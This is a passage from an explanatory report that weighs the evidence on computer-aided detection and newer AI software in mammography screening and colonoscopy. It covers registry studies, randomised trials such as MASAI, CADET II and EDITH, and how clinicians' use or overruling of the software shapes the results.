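If detection software raises the number of cancers a clinic finds from 100 to 110 in the first year, the number then returns to 100, because a clinic can't keep finding more cancers than develop. Women still benefit, because each year the radiologists find ten of the cancers one year sooner than they would have without it. A before-and-after study that counts cancers over several years will largely miss this benefit. Nishikawa concluded that such studies should instead check whether the cancers found are smaller and at an earlier stage, while Levman recommended comparing detection during the first round of screening.

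The large comparisons do show the flat detection rates that this argument predicts.

| Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 3.49 | 3.55 |
| Seven adopters in the 2007 study | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| 25 adopters in the study by Fenton and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Charlotte, compared with the first of two readers | 4.12 | 4.20 |
| Digital mammograms in the 2015 study | 4.1 | 4.1 |

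The fall in the third row disappeared after adjustment (odds ratio 1.01). But rates would also stay flat if CAD did nothing, so researchers need evidence that distinguishes between the two explanations.

The first-year rise would be one such sign. Facilities in the 2007 study used CAD for an average of 18 months. In Nishikawa's example, detection over that period would be about 7% higher than before. The facilities recorded a rise of about 1%, but the confidence interval runs from a 15% fall to a 20% rise, so these data can't confirm or rule out a temporary increase.

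Tumour size and stage are a better test of CAD, and the results are unfavourable. MDedge gives adjusted odds ratios from the 2011 study of 0.97 for finding an invasive cancer at stage I rather than later, and 0.92 for finding it at 15 mm or smaller. Neither differed significantly from 1. In the unadjusted figures that Yee reports, the share of invasive cancers at stage I fell from 60% to 58%, and average size rose from 18.6 to 19.4 mm. If CAD had brought forward the diagnosis of one cancer in ten, and this had moved half of those into stage I, that share would have risen by about 5 percentage points. With over 1,000 cancers in the CAD group, the study had a fair chance of detecting such a change.

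Interval cancers should also become rarer if CAD helps radiologists find some of them at the previous screen. In the 2015 study, they were slightly more common with CAD (adjusted odds ratio 1.14, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.50). The confidence interval is hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than 13%, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

CAD seemed to find more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside a milk duct. In the 2015 study, the rate was 1.2 cases per thousand examinations with CAD and 0.9 without it, a significant difference after adjustment. In the 2007 study, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found at facilities that adopted CAD. These results are consistent with the software being best at detecting specks of calcium, which is how DCIS often appears on a mammogram.

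Levman interprets the extra DCIS as a benefit, because cancers found before they become invasive have a better prognosis. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, Fenton's team later wrote that treating DCIS may prevent an invasive cancer, but also raised concern about overdiagnosis, finding and treating a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Some DCIS never becomes invasive. If the extra diagnoses were preventing many invasive cancers, invasive cancers should become less common in later years. The 2015 study found slightly fewer of them with CAD, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

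Levman's separate argument that these studies overstate unaided sensitivity can't explain why the 107 radiologists had lower sensitivity with CAD than without it. The uncounted cancers can hide a gain from CAD, but they wouldn't by themselves make CAD look harmful.

### The software as radiologists used it

After the 2011 study, some specialists questioned how radiologists were using CAD. In Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh suggested that radiologists might have become complacent about faint masses, which the software marked less reliably than calcium. Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast-imaging consultancy, blamed radiologists who looked at the marks before the images. Fenton also thought doctors in daily practice might follow the intended procedure less strictly than those in a study.

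Differences in how radiologists used CAD could explain why the sequential studies were more favourable than the registry studies. In Texas, radiologists had to record an unaided decision first, so they used CAD as a second reader. The registries recorded whether a facility had CAD, but not whether its radiologists finished reading before they opened the prompts. In some of the readings labelled "with CAD", radiologists may have viewed the prompts while they were still reading, and in a few they may not have viewed them. The registry studies therefore estimate the effect of installing the software, including any misuse, and can't show how well it would have worked if everyone had followed the instructions.

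The effect of installing the software is what matters to an insurer deciding whether to pay for it. A clinic that can enforce an unaided first reading might do better than the average in these studies. But if the unaided readings in the sequential studies were less careful than ordinary ones, those studies probably set an upper limit on the benefit the clinic could expect.

### Observational studies of newer AI

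Results for newer AI look much better, although researchers have again relied on before-and-after comparisons. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated DeepHealth's software at five US practices. Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening* reports that cancer detection rose by 21.6% and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose by 15%. Recall rates stayed about the same, as those two increases imply a relative rise of only about 6%, for example from 10% to 10.6% of women.

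The study included 579,583 examinations, of which 208,891 used the AI, according to a summary by OwnYourAI. Detection rose by similar amounts in women with dense and non-dense breasts. The sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the overall increase. Allegretto notes in *AI-driven workflow delivers equitable breast cancer care* that the researchers include DeepHealth employees.

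*Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* describes the same deployment. Radiologists had previously used older CAD. The new software showed them outlined lesions and a category of suspicion while they read. If it then judged that the radiologist might have missed something, it sent the case to a breast-imaging expert for review. Because the comparison is between the older CAD and new software combined with extra human review, it can't show how much of the gain came from the prompts and how much from the experts.

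Nishikawa's argument, once used to defend CAD, is a reason for caution here. The AI group was screened from August to December 2022, just after the practices adopted the system, when detection should rise most because radiologists are finding cancers left over from earlier rounds. In Nishikawa's example, even perfect reading could raise detection by only 20%, and only for a year. Unless the women screened in the two periods differed, an increase of 21.6% would mean that radiologists had been missing more than a fifth of new cancers or that the AI was finding some cancers more than a year early.

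The outcomes in that account were detection, recall and the share of recalled women with cancer, all of which a practice can measure soon after screening. Whether women benefit will depend on later rounds, when a real improvement should lead to fewer interval cancers and fewer advanced-stage cancers.

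## Randomised trials in breast screening

The studies of routine US practice compared clinics, periods or radiologists that differed in more than their software. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning each woman's mammograms to a reading method at random. The result still depends on how the software is used in reading and on the control arm. The main trials come from Europe, where the usual control is reading by two radiologists.

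### One reader with older software against two readers

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes CADET II, an English trial of older CAD software on film mammograms. Gilbert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women in a 1:1:28 ratio to double reading (about 1,000 women), single reading with CAD (about 1,000), or both (about 29,000).

The main comparison comes from the 29,000 women whose mammograms were examined both by two readers in the usual way and by a single reader with computer-aided detection (CAD). Because both methods were tested on the same women, neither could look better just because it happened to receive more cancers or easier ones. The two small groups, whose mammograms were examined by only one of the methods, probably also helped, since a reader could never be sure that anyone else would check a given mammogram.

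Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and single reading with CAD found 198. If the 227 are all the cancers found by at least one method, both methods found 170, only double reading found 29, and only single reading with CAD found 28. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for single reading with CAD, a difference of about five women per thousand.

The trial therefore tested whether one reader with CAD can replace two readers. It doesn't show that CAD helps one reader, because nobody measured what the single reader would have found without it. The published result would be the same whether that reader would have found 198 cancers without CAD or 170. In the first case, CAD added nothing, and the second human reader added only one cancer. In the other, CAD added 28.

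Other studies of double reading can help narrow down how many cancers CAD added. The European guidelines suggest that a second reader finds about one extra cancer per thousand women, and another pooled analysis puts the figure at 0.44. Among 29,000 women, that makes 13 to 29 cancers, so CAD would have added roughly 12 to 28. This is a reasonable argument for CAD, but it assumes that second readers at the three English centres found extra cancers at the same rate as those in other studies.

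### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer software that uses deep learning. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the trial's design and the results for the first 80,033 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, for 105,934 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

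After a radiographer took the mammograms, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The women and the radiographers didn't know the assignments, but the radiologists did. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit in Malmö, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologist could see from the start. The reading then went as follows:

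1. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
2. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist first read the images without the software's marks and then with them.
3. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the researchers told radiologists to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

Radiologists had the score while reading but used the marks for a second look. In both groups, when two people read a case, the second could see the first reader's opinion.

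The table combines the final results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
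| Interval cancers per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above, mostly over 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Since specificity was the same in both groups, a greater willingness to recall women can't explain it. In the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, so the AI group needed 44.3% fewer. Lång and colleagues didn't measure the time saved, but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

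### What non-inferiority means

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to unacceptably more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method may be, and the method passes only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference leaves open the possibility that the new method is worse.

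The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing the harm of extra interval cancers against the reduction in workload. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI met the margin. An 18% increase, the upper end of the interval, would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers with AI. That is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, which is encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues present those counts as descriptive and don't test them.

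The control arm doesn't seem to have done badly, because its detection rate was about 5 per thousand, the usual rate for this screening programme. If it had done badly, matching it would mean little.

The rates in the table imply that radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screens. Most of the extra cancers therefore wouldn't have caused symptoms within the follow-up period. Some would have been found at the next screen, so AI brought the diagnosis forward, and others might never have harmed the woman.

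In the first 80,033 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, which raises the possibility of overdiagnosis. The whole-trial results in the position paper are more reassuring, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help to show whether AI led to overdiagnosis. If AI mainly found cancers early, radiologists should then find more cancers in the control group than in the AI group. Overdiagnosis would be more likely if the total in the control group never caught up. Part of the 29% rise in detection may also be temporary, for the reason Nishikawa gave about older CAD.

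### Sorting and marking in one package

MASAI can't show which part of the procedure produced the benefit. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible risk score, the marks and the instruction about the highest-risk examinations. To separate the effects of sorting and marking, researchers would need four groups: sorting alone, marking alone, both and neither.

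Sorting the scans by risk may by itself have done much to help radiologists notice cancers. Of the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10, and screening found cancer in 208 of them, or one in 14. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, it found six cancers, or one in about 5,000. A radiologist reading the high-risk list therefore saw cancer more than ten times as often as in ordinary screening. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a test set where cancer was common, and sorting also makes cancer more common among the high-risk scans that radiologists read in the clinic.

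Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew the risk score to become more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less suspicious of low-risk ones, and designed the trial to take advantage of that bias. However, a low score could lead a radiologist to dismiss a visible cancer. The interval cancer result limits how often this can have happened overall, but the researchers acknowledge that over-reliance could still grow after years of use.

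Radiologists often overrode the software. They recalled women after 189 of the 490 examinations in the highest-risk category, and 136 of these women had cancer. They cleared the other 301 examinations, although they had been instructed to recall all but obvious false positives.

The software did not analyse the control group's mammograms during the trial, so the results do not show which of that group's interval cancers it would have marked. The researchers planned to store the images and analyse them later with updated software. That analysis could supply some of the missing terms in the probability model.

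### AI in place of the second radiologist

The ScreenTrustCAD study also tested AI as an independent second reader, but it was not randomised. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram without seeing one another's results. Two radiologists then discussed every flagged case with the AI's output in view. Few of the women flagged only by AI were recalled.

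The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged. The second radiologist flagged eight that both the first radiologist and the AI had missed. Replacing the second radiologist with AI would therefore find 11 more cancers overall, an increase of 4%.

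Dembrower and colleagues also set a margin, under which they would have accepted up to 15% fewer detected cancers, because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study were 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. The AI did much better than that. But a margin based on differences between radiologists would allow a programme to replace an excellent reader with an AI that performs like a poor one.

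This design can test whether AI can replace one radiologist at the initial reading, as long as two radiologists still discuss every flagged case. It can't be used to compare interval cancers, because all three readers examined every woman's mammograms. When only the AI had flagged a woman, the radiologists discussing her case knew that two colleagues had judged her mammograms normal, whereas in actual use only one would have. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the AI look less useful than it was.

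According to Karolinska Institutet (2023), one radiologist supported by AI has assessed the hospital's screening mammograms since June 2023. The hospital made this change before interval cancer results were available.

### When people overrule a correct AI

The AI flagged many healthy women in these studies, so the benefit depends on how well people decide which flags to accept. ScreenTrustCAD used a consensus discussion to decide, while British programmes use arbitration.

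GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation, is a useful comparison with ScreenTrustCAD. Its report, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describes a live test in which readers couldn't see the AI's result until routine double reading was complete. If the AI had flagged a woman whom the readers were not going to recall, her case was reviewed again. The study didn't randomise women, and it simulated the procedures in which AI would replace a reader.

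| Cases reviewed only because of the AI | ScreenTrustCAD | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,898 | 1,345 |
| Women recalled | 87 (4.6%) | 55 (4.1%) |
| Cancers found | 19 | 11 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22% | 20% |

The two studies used different software in different countries, yet reviewers dismissed about 95% of these flags in both. In GEMINI, 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the area hadn't changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram. Four of the 11 cancers were in women whom arbitrators had already decided not to recall, so the AI's flags sometimes led to corrections of arbitration decisions as well as initial readings.

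Neither set of figures shows how many of the dismissed women had cancer. Warren and colleagues could measure this because of their long follow-up. Their 22 arbitrating readers, who worked in pairs on 8,732 cases, correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall. They also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, which makes about 25 correct dismissals for each harmful one.

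Even so, arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage. We calculate from the published sensitivities that one reader plus AI initially flagged about 70 more of the 723 women with cancer than two human readers did. After arbitration, the difference fell to nine women.

The misplaced marks showed that some of that lead was luck, but in 44 of the women the arbitrators dismissed, the AI had marked every known cancer correctly in at least one view. If arbitrators had recalled all 44, sensitivity would have been about 55% instead of 49%. These women were hard to pick out because more than nine in ten of the cases sent to arbitration involved healthy women.

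The readers had access to earlier mammograms for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI doesn't analyse earlier images. A reader who sees no change over three years may reasonably decide that a mark is harmless, and will sometimes be wrong about a slow-growing cancer. The AI had also placed an average of 1.27 false marks on each woman's mammograms, which could have distracted readers from the correct ones.

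Distrust of AI can also improve decisions. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader was more likely to correct a wrong first opinion if it came from AI than from a human, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the software raised more false alarms.

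Arbitration uses up some of the time that AI saves. At the centre in Warren and colleagues' study that arbitrated only disagreements, the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other centre, which arbitrated every proposed recall, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. If arbitration took five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

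Leaving human arbitrators out of a study can make AI look much more useful. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same Google system, calculated that replacing one reader with AI would raise detection from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per thousand women at sites that arbitrate every recall. When Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate the cases, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per thousand, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. The two studies covered different women, so arbitration may not explain the whole difference.

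### The large UK trial

EDITH, a British trial, will test both uses of AI against the same control. Its entry in the public ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* puts the number at nearly 700,000 and reports that recruitment began in Cambridge in November 2026.

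The researchers will randomise clinic days rather than individual women. On a given day, everyone at a clinic will have one of three procedures:

- two human readers, as now;
- one human reader, followed by AI as an independent second reader;
- AI sorting, with one human reader for low-risk examinations and two for high-risk ones.

In the sorting arm, examinations with very high scores will always go to arbitration. The researchers will randomly assign one AI product to each centre, and each centre will use its product to run all three procedures. Differences between centres therefore shouldn't favour any procedure.

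EDITH tests whether either use of AI changes detection by at least one cancer per thousand women. The non-inferiority margin for recalls is two extra per thousand. Results for interval cancers will come after more than three years of follow-up or a second screening round. With about 220,000 women in each arm, the trial is close to the size needed to detect a one-fifth fall in interval cancers at the Norwegian rate. British women wait three years between screens, so there should be more interval cancers, although randomising whole days makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

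Two humans will read the mammograms that the AI can't, for example because of implants, but the women will stay in their assigned group for the analysis. The measured benefit will therefore be smaller than in studies that exclude such women, and closer to the likely benefit across a whole programme. Warren and colleagues excluded nearly 9% of women for such reasons.

### German and Korean studies

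Two other large prospective studies did not randomise women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on one of them, PRAIM, which compared examinations with and without AI support in Germany's double-reading programme. Cancer detection was about 18% higher with AI, but radiologists chose whether to use it for each examination. If they used it more often when a mammogram already looked suspicious, the AI group would contain more cancers even if the software had no effect. Statistical adjustment can reduce this bias, but only to the extent that the reasons for the choice were recorded.

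Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, studied single reading in South Korea's national programme. Breast radiologists found 123 cancers without AI and 140 with it, and recall rates didn't differ significantly. One specialist reading without AI is the right control for a single-reading clinic. But as in the early CAD studies, radiologists read the same women's mammograms without AI and then with it, so some of the 17 extra cancers may be due to the second look or to a less careful first look.

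### Why the results look better than the older record

Software has improved, most clearly by producing fewer false prompts. Warren and colleagues counted 0.12 false marks per healthy woman, compared with 1.59 per case in an earlier British study of older CAD. For the invented tool and radiologist in the probability model, this drop would reduce the false prompts for each useful one from about 2,650 to 200, giving radiologists much better reason to take a prompt seriously.

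Better software can't be the whole explanation. In CADET II, an English trial, a single reader with the older kind of software also matched two readers, while US registries were finding no benefit from CAD in routine use. The CADET II readers worked under a trial's rules, and similar rules may have helped the readers in Malmö.

Newer versions also don't necessarily improve on the cancers that matter most, which are those radiologists didn't find at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version family used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian mammograms. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45%.

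The way radiologists use the software has changed as much as the software itself. Older CAD marked the mammograms but left radiologists with the same list, in which nearly every woman was healthy. In MASAI, the software also determined whose mammograms got a second human reader, and it put most of the cancers in a short list. Radiologists can benefit from this sorting without trusting individual marks.

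MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, who are harder to outperform than one, so the choice of control can't explain its higher detection rate. But an unchanged result is more valuable against this control, because AI can replace some second readings. In the 2015 US study, CAD made no clear difference to interval cancers, so the clinics had paid for software without a measurable benefit. There was no clear difference in MASAI either, but the radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings. Clinics with one reader per mammogram couldn't get this reduction, because they have no second reading to remove.

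The most plausible explanation is that better software and a better way of using it both contributed. No trial has yet separated their effects, so a hospital that buys the software without adopting the sorting procedure can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

### What a US clinic can take from the trials

The European trials offer indirect evidence for US clinics where one radiologist reads each mammogram. AI-supported reading should do better than one radiologist if it does at least as well as two, and two do better than one. But MASAI's AI group still had two readers for the highest-risk examinations, which accounted for 85% of the cancers found. A US clinic could likewise arrange a second reading of its highest-scoring examinations. In Malmö these were 7% of the total, so the extra work would be modest.

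The benefit might be smaller in the United States because radiologists there recall far more women. In the two-bell-curve model, the peaks for MASAI are 2.81 standard deviations apart with double reading and 3.03 with AI. That increase raised sensitivity by 6.7 points for the Swedish readers, who recalled 1.5% of healthy women, but it would add only about 2.6 points for readers who recall 9%, which is close to the US figure. The model is rough, but readers with a low threshold for recall leave fewer cancers for AI to find. They also cause more false alarms, which AI might help reduce, although MASAI found no improvement in specificity.

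Risk categories may not transfer between screening populations either. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a test of almost the same software version as the one used in Malmö, on 26,693 digital mammograms at a US centre. The software placed 14% of them in its elevated-risk category, twice the share that received a score of 10 in Malmö. According to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*, that category contained 74.4% of the cancers, while radiologists without AI found 88.6% and recalled only 7.2% of women. A US clinic would need to check how the software sorts its own patients before using the score to assign readers.

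US clinics also make much more use of tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles. In a comment on the cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter, a co-author of the 2007 registry study raised this difference, along with single reading and higher false-positive rates, and warned against generalising from Sweden.

A US trial called PRISM is randomly assigning mammograms to be read by a radiologist alone, as most US clinics do now, or by a radiologist with AI. This comparison can measure what AI adds to one reader, which neither CADET II nor MASAI could do.

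## Colonoscopy: randomised trials and routine use

Dozens of randomised trials in colonoscopy have, like PRISM, compared one doctor using software with one working alone. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while drawing the camera back. The aim is usually to find and remove polyps, small growths that sometimes turn into cancer. ASGBI's *The AI in the room* explains that detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The endoscopist decides what the marked spot is and whether to remove it.

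The software draws boxes around possible polyps while the endoscopist is still searching, so this is concurrent use, with no unaided reading first. Mammography software examines the same four images as the radiologist, but in colonoscopy the endoscopist chooses what the camera shows, and the software can't mark a polyp that stays hidden behind a fold. Suppose a group of patients has 100 polyps, of which 80 come into view and the endoscopist notices 60. Perfect software could raise the number found to 80, but finding the other 20 would take better steering of the camera or a cleaner bowel.

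### The adenoma detection rate

Adenomas are a common type of polyp that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, normally confirmed by a pathologist. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Unlike sensitivity, a clinic can calculate this rate without knowing how many adenomas its doctors missed.

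The adenoma detection rate does not reflect the number or size of the adenomas found in each patient. An endoscopist who finds one adenoma and misses four others in the same patient scores as well as one who finds all five, and a 3 mm adenoma counts as much as a 15 mm one. Endoscopists can also raise their rate by removing more tiny, doubtful lesions, much as radiologists can raise sensitivity by recalling more women.

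Clinical experts advising the English health service also warned in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) that raising detection with AI might prevent fewer cancers than earlier evidence suggests. That evidence, which links higher detection to fewer cancers, predates AI and probably reflects better technique that brought more of the bowel into view, which software doesn't do.

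### What the randomised trials found

Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table combines results from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) position statement *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* and the review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. The ratios come from pooling the trials, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the percentages.

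| Measure | Without software | With software | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
| Patients with an advanced lesion found | 11.5% | 12.7% | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |
| Patients with a non-neoplastic polyp found | 28.8% | 34.0% | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) |
| Adenomas missed, in tandem trials | 35.3% | 16.1% | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.60) |

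Per 1,000 patients, endoscopists using software found an adenoma in 80 more people than those not using it, an advanced lesion in 12 more and a non-neoplastic polyp in 52 more. Advanced lesions are the most likely to become cancer, because of their size or how they look under a microscope. Non-neoplastic polyps are not precancerous.

Most of the extra adenomas were small. The ESGE statement gives an average gain of 0.22 adenomas per colonoscopy but only 0.01 advanced adenomas, so about one in 20 of the extra adenomas was advanced. Endoscopists seldom overlook a large polyp once it is in view, so software helps less with large polyps. When NICE's reviewers pooled the trials of each product separately, they found no significant gain in advanced adenomas for any product. Each of those analyses used only part of the data, so they don't rule out the small gain in the full set.

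In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,356 people at hospitals in Taiwan where adenoma detection was already high. Detection with software was not unacceptably worse than without it, but was significantly higher only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test. That increase came from tiny adenomas and meant earlier repeat colonoscopies under US guidelines.

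### Tandem examinations and the lack of blinding

In a tandem trial, each patient has two colonoscopies in a row, and adenomas found only in the second count as missed by the first. Researchers randomise whether the first colonoscopy uses software. With software, the miss rate fell from 35.3% to 16.1%, which means endoscopists would find 30% more adenomas. This is close to the 26% rise across the trials in adenomas found per colonoscopy, from 0.78 to 0.98.

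Tandem trials underestimate the true miss rate because they don't count adenomas that stay out of view in both examinations. They can also exaggerate the relative benefit of software if the second examination uses the opposite method to the first. Suppose 100 adenomas come into view, an endoscopist finds 60% of them alone and 70% with software, and misses in the two examinations are unrelated. Software then reduces the number missed from 40 to 30, a relative reduction of 25%. In either order, the two examinations together find 88 adenomas, of which the first misses 28 without software or 18 with it, so the trial would report a relative reduction of about 36%.

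| First examination | Found first | Found only second | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 60 | 28 | 32% | 40% |
| With software | 70 | 18 | 20% | 30% |

Software cuts the true miss rate by a quarter, but the measured rate falls by more than a third because the second check after an unaided examination is more sensitive and finds more of what it missed.

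Endoscopists in any of these trials know whether the software is on, because they can see the boxes. In *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*, Seager, Sharp and colleagues (2024) didn't tell the pathologists and statisticians which patients were assigned to the software. That keeps the assignment from biasing the diagnosis of removed polyps, but not the endoscopist's search for them. An endoscopist who wants the software to succeed may inspect the bowel more thoroughly when it is on, or less thoroughly when it is off. In the pooled trials, endoscopists took about half a minute longer to withdraw the camera with the software on. This doesn't show that they searched harder, because extra polyps take time to examine and remove.

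### Results outside the early trials

GI Genius, a widely used product, had increased detection in randomised trials. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum and colleagues, 2023) reports no improvement when it was used for three months in routine work at Stanford. Patel and colleagues then pooled non-randomised studies and found no significant effect on adenoma detection in routine practice. After a similar result at another large US centre, Rex wondered in *Another Real World U.S. Trial of Computer Aided Detection Fails to Impress* why the software had performed so much better in trials than in clinics.

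However, some randomised trials have also had disappointing results, and some studies of routine use have been favourable. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas and colleagues (2024) randomised patients of experienced endoscopists at seven hospitals. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* describes a trial with ten experienced examiners. The other two studies in the table are observational. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compares examinations with and without software, and *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* compares periods before and after three doctors at a rural US centre began using it.

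| Study | Colonoscopies | Detection without software | Detection with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas and colleagues, randomised | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Private practices, randomised | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Routine use, observational | 17,604 | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Rural centre, before and after | 2,872 | 30.1% | 35.8% |

Small trials with no significant gain are weaker evidence against the software than they look. The counts from Maas and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of 9, which is compatible with the pooled gain of 8 points. In the private practices, the interval is from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 7.7, which only just excludes the pooled gain. The routine-use study is much more precise, and it found a gain of only about 2 points, with no gain in advanced adenomas.

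The largest study, of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 139 US Veterans Health Administration (VA) facilities, is more favourable. The VA randomly chose which facilities would receive GI Genius devices. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the other 97. The net gain of 4.9 points is a relative increase of about 10% in the share of patients with an adenoma found, half the relative gain in the pooled trials. The researchers' adjusted estimate of 22% is higher because it matches the increase in the odds of detection, which is larger than the increase in the share of patients.

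Software can therefore increase detection in routine work. The VA result doesn't settle whether patients benefit, because the researchers had no data on polyp size or advanced adenomas. Cancer detection didn't differ significantly between the groups.

### Why the gains vary

Doctors outside a trial can leave the software off or ignore the boxes it draws. For *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the Stanford endoscopists to see whether behaviour like this helped explain the trial's negative result. At the centre Rex discusses, 82% of the endoscopists surveyed complained of too many false positives and 58% found the software distracting.

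Optional use explains some of the smaller gain at the VA, but probably not all of it. About three-quarters of the 124 VA endoscopists who answered a survey said they used the software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, though respondents may have been keener users than their colleagues. If the software was on in 80% of all examinations, and the rest gained nothing, a net gain of 4.9 points would mean a gain of about 6 points when it was on.

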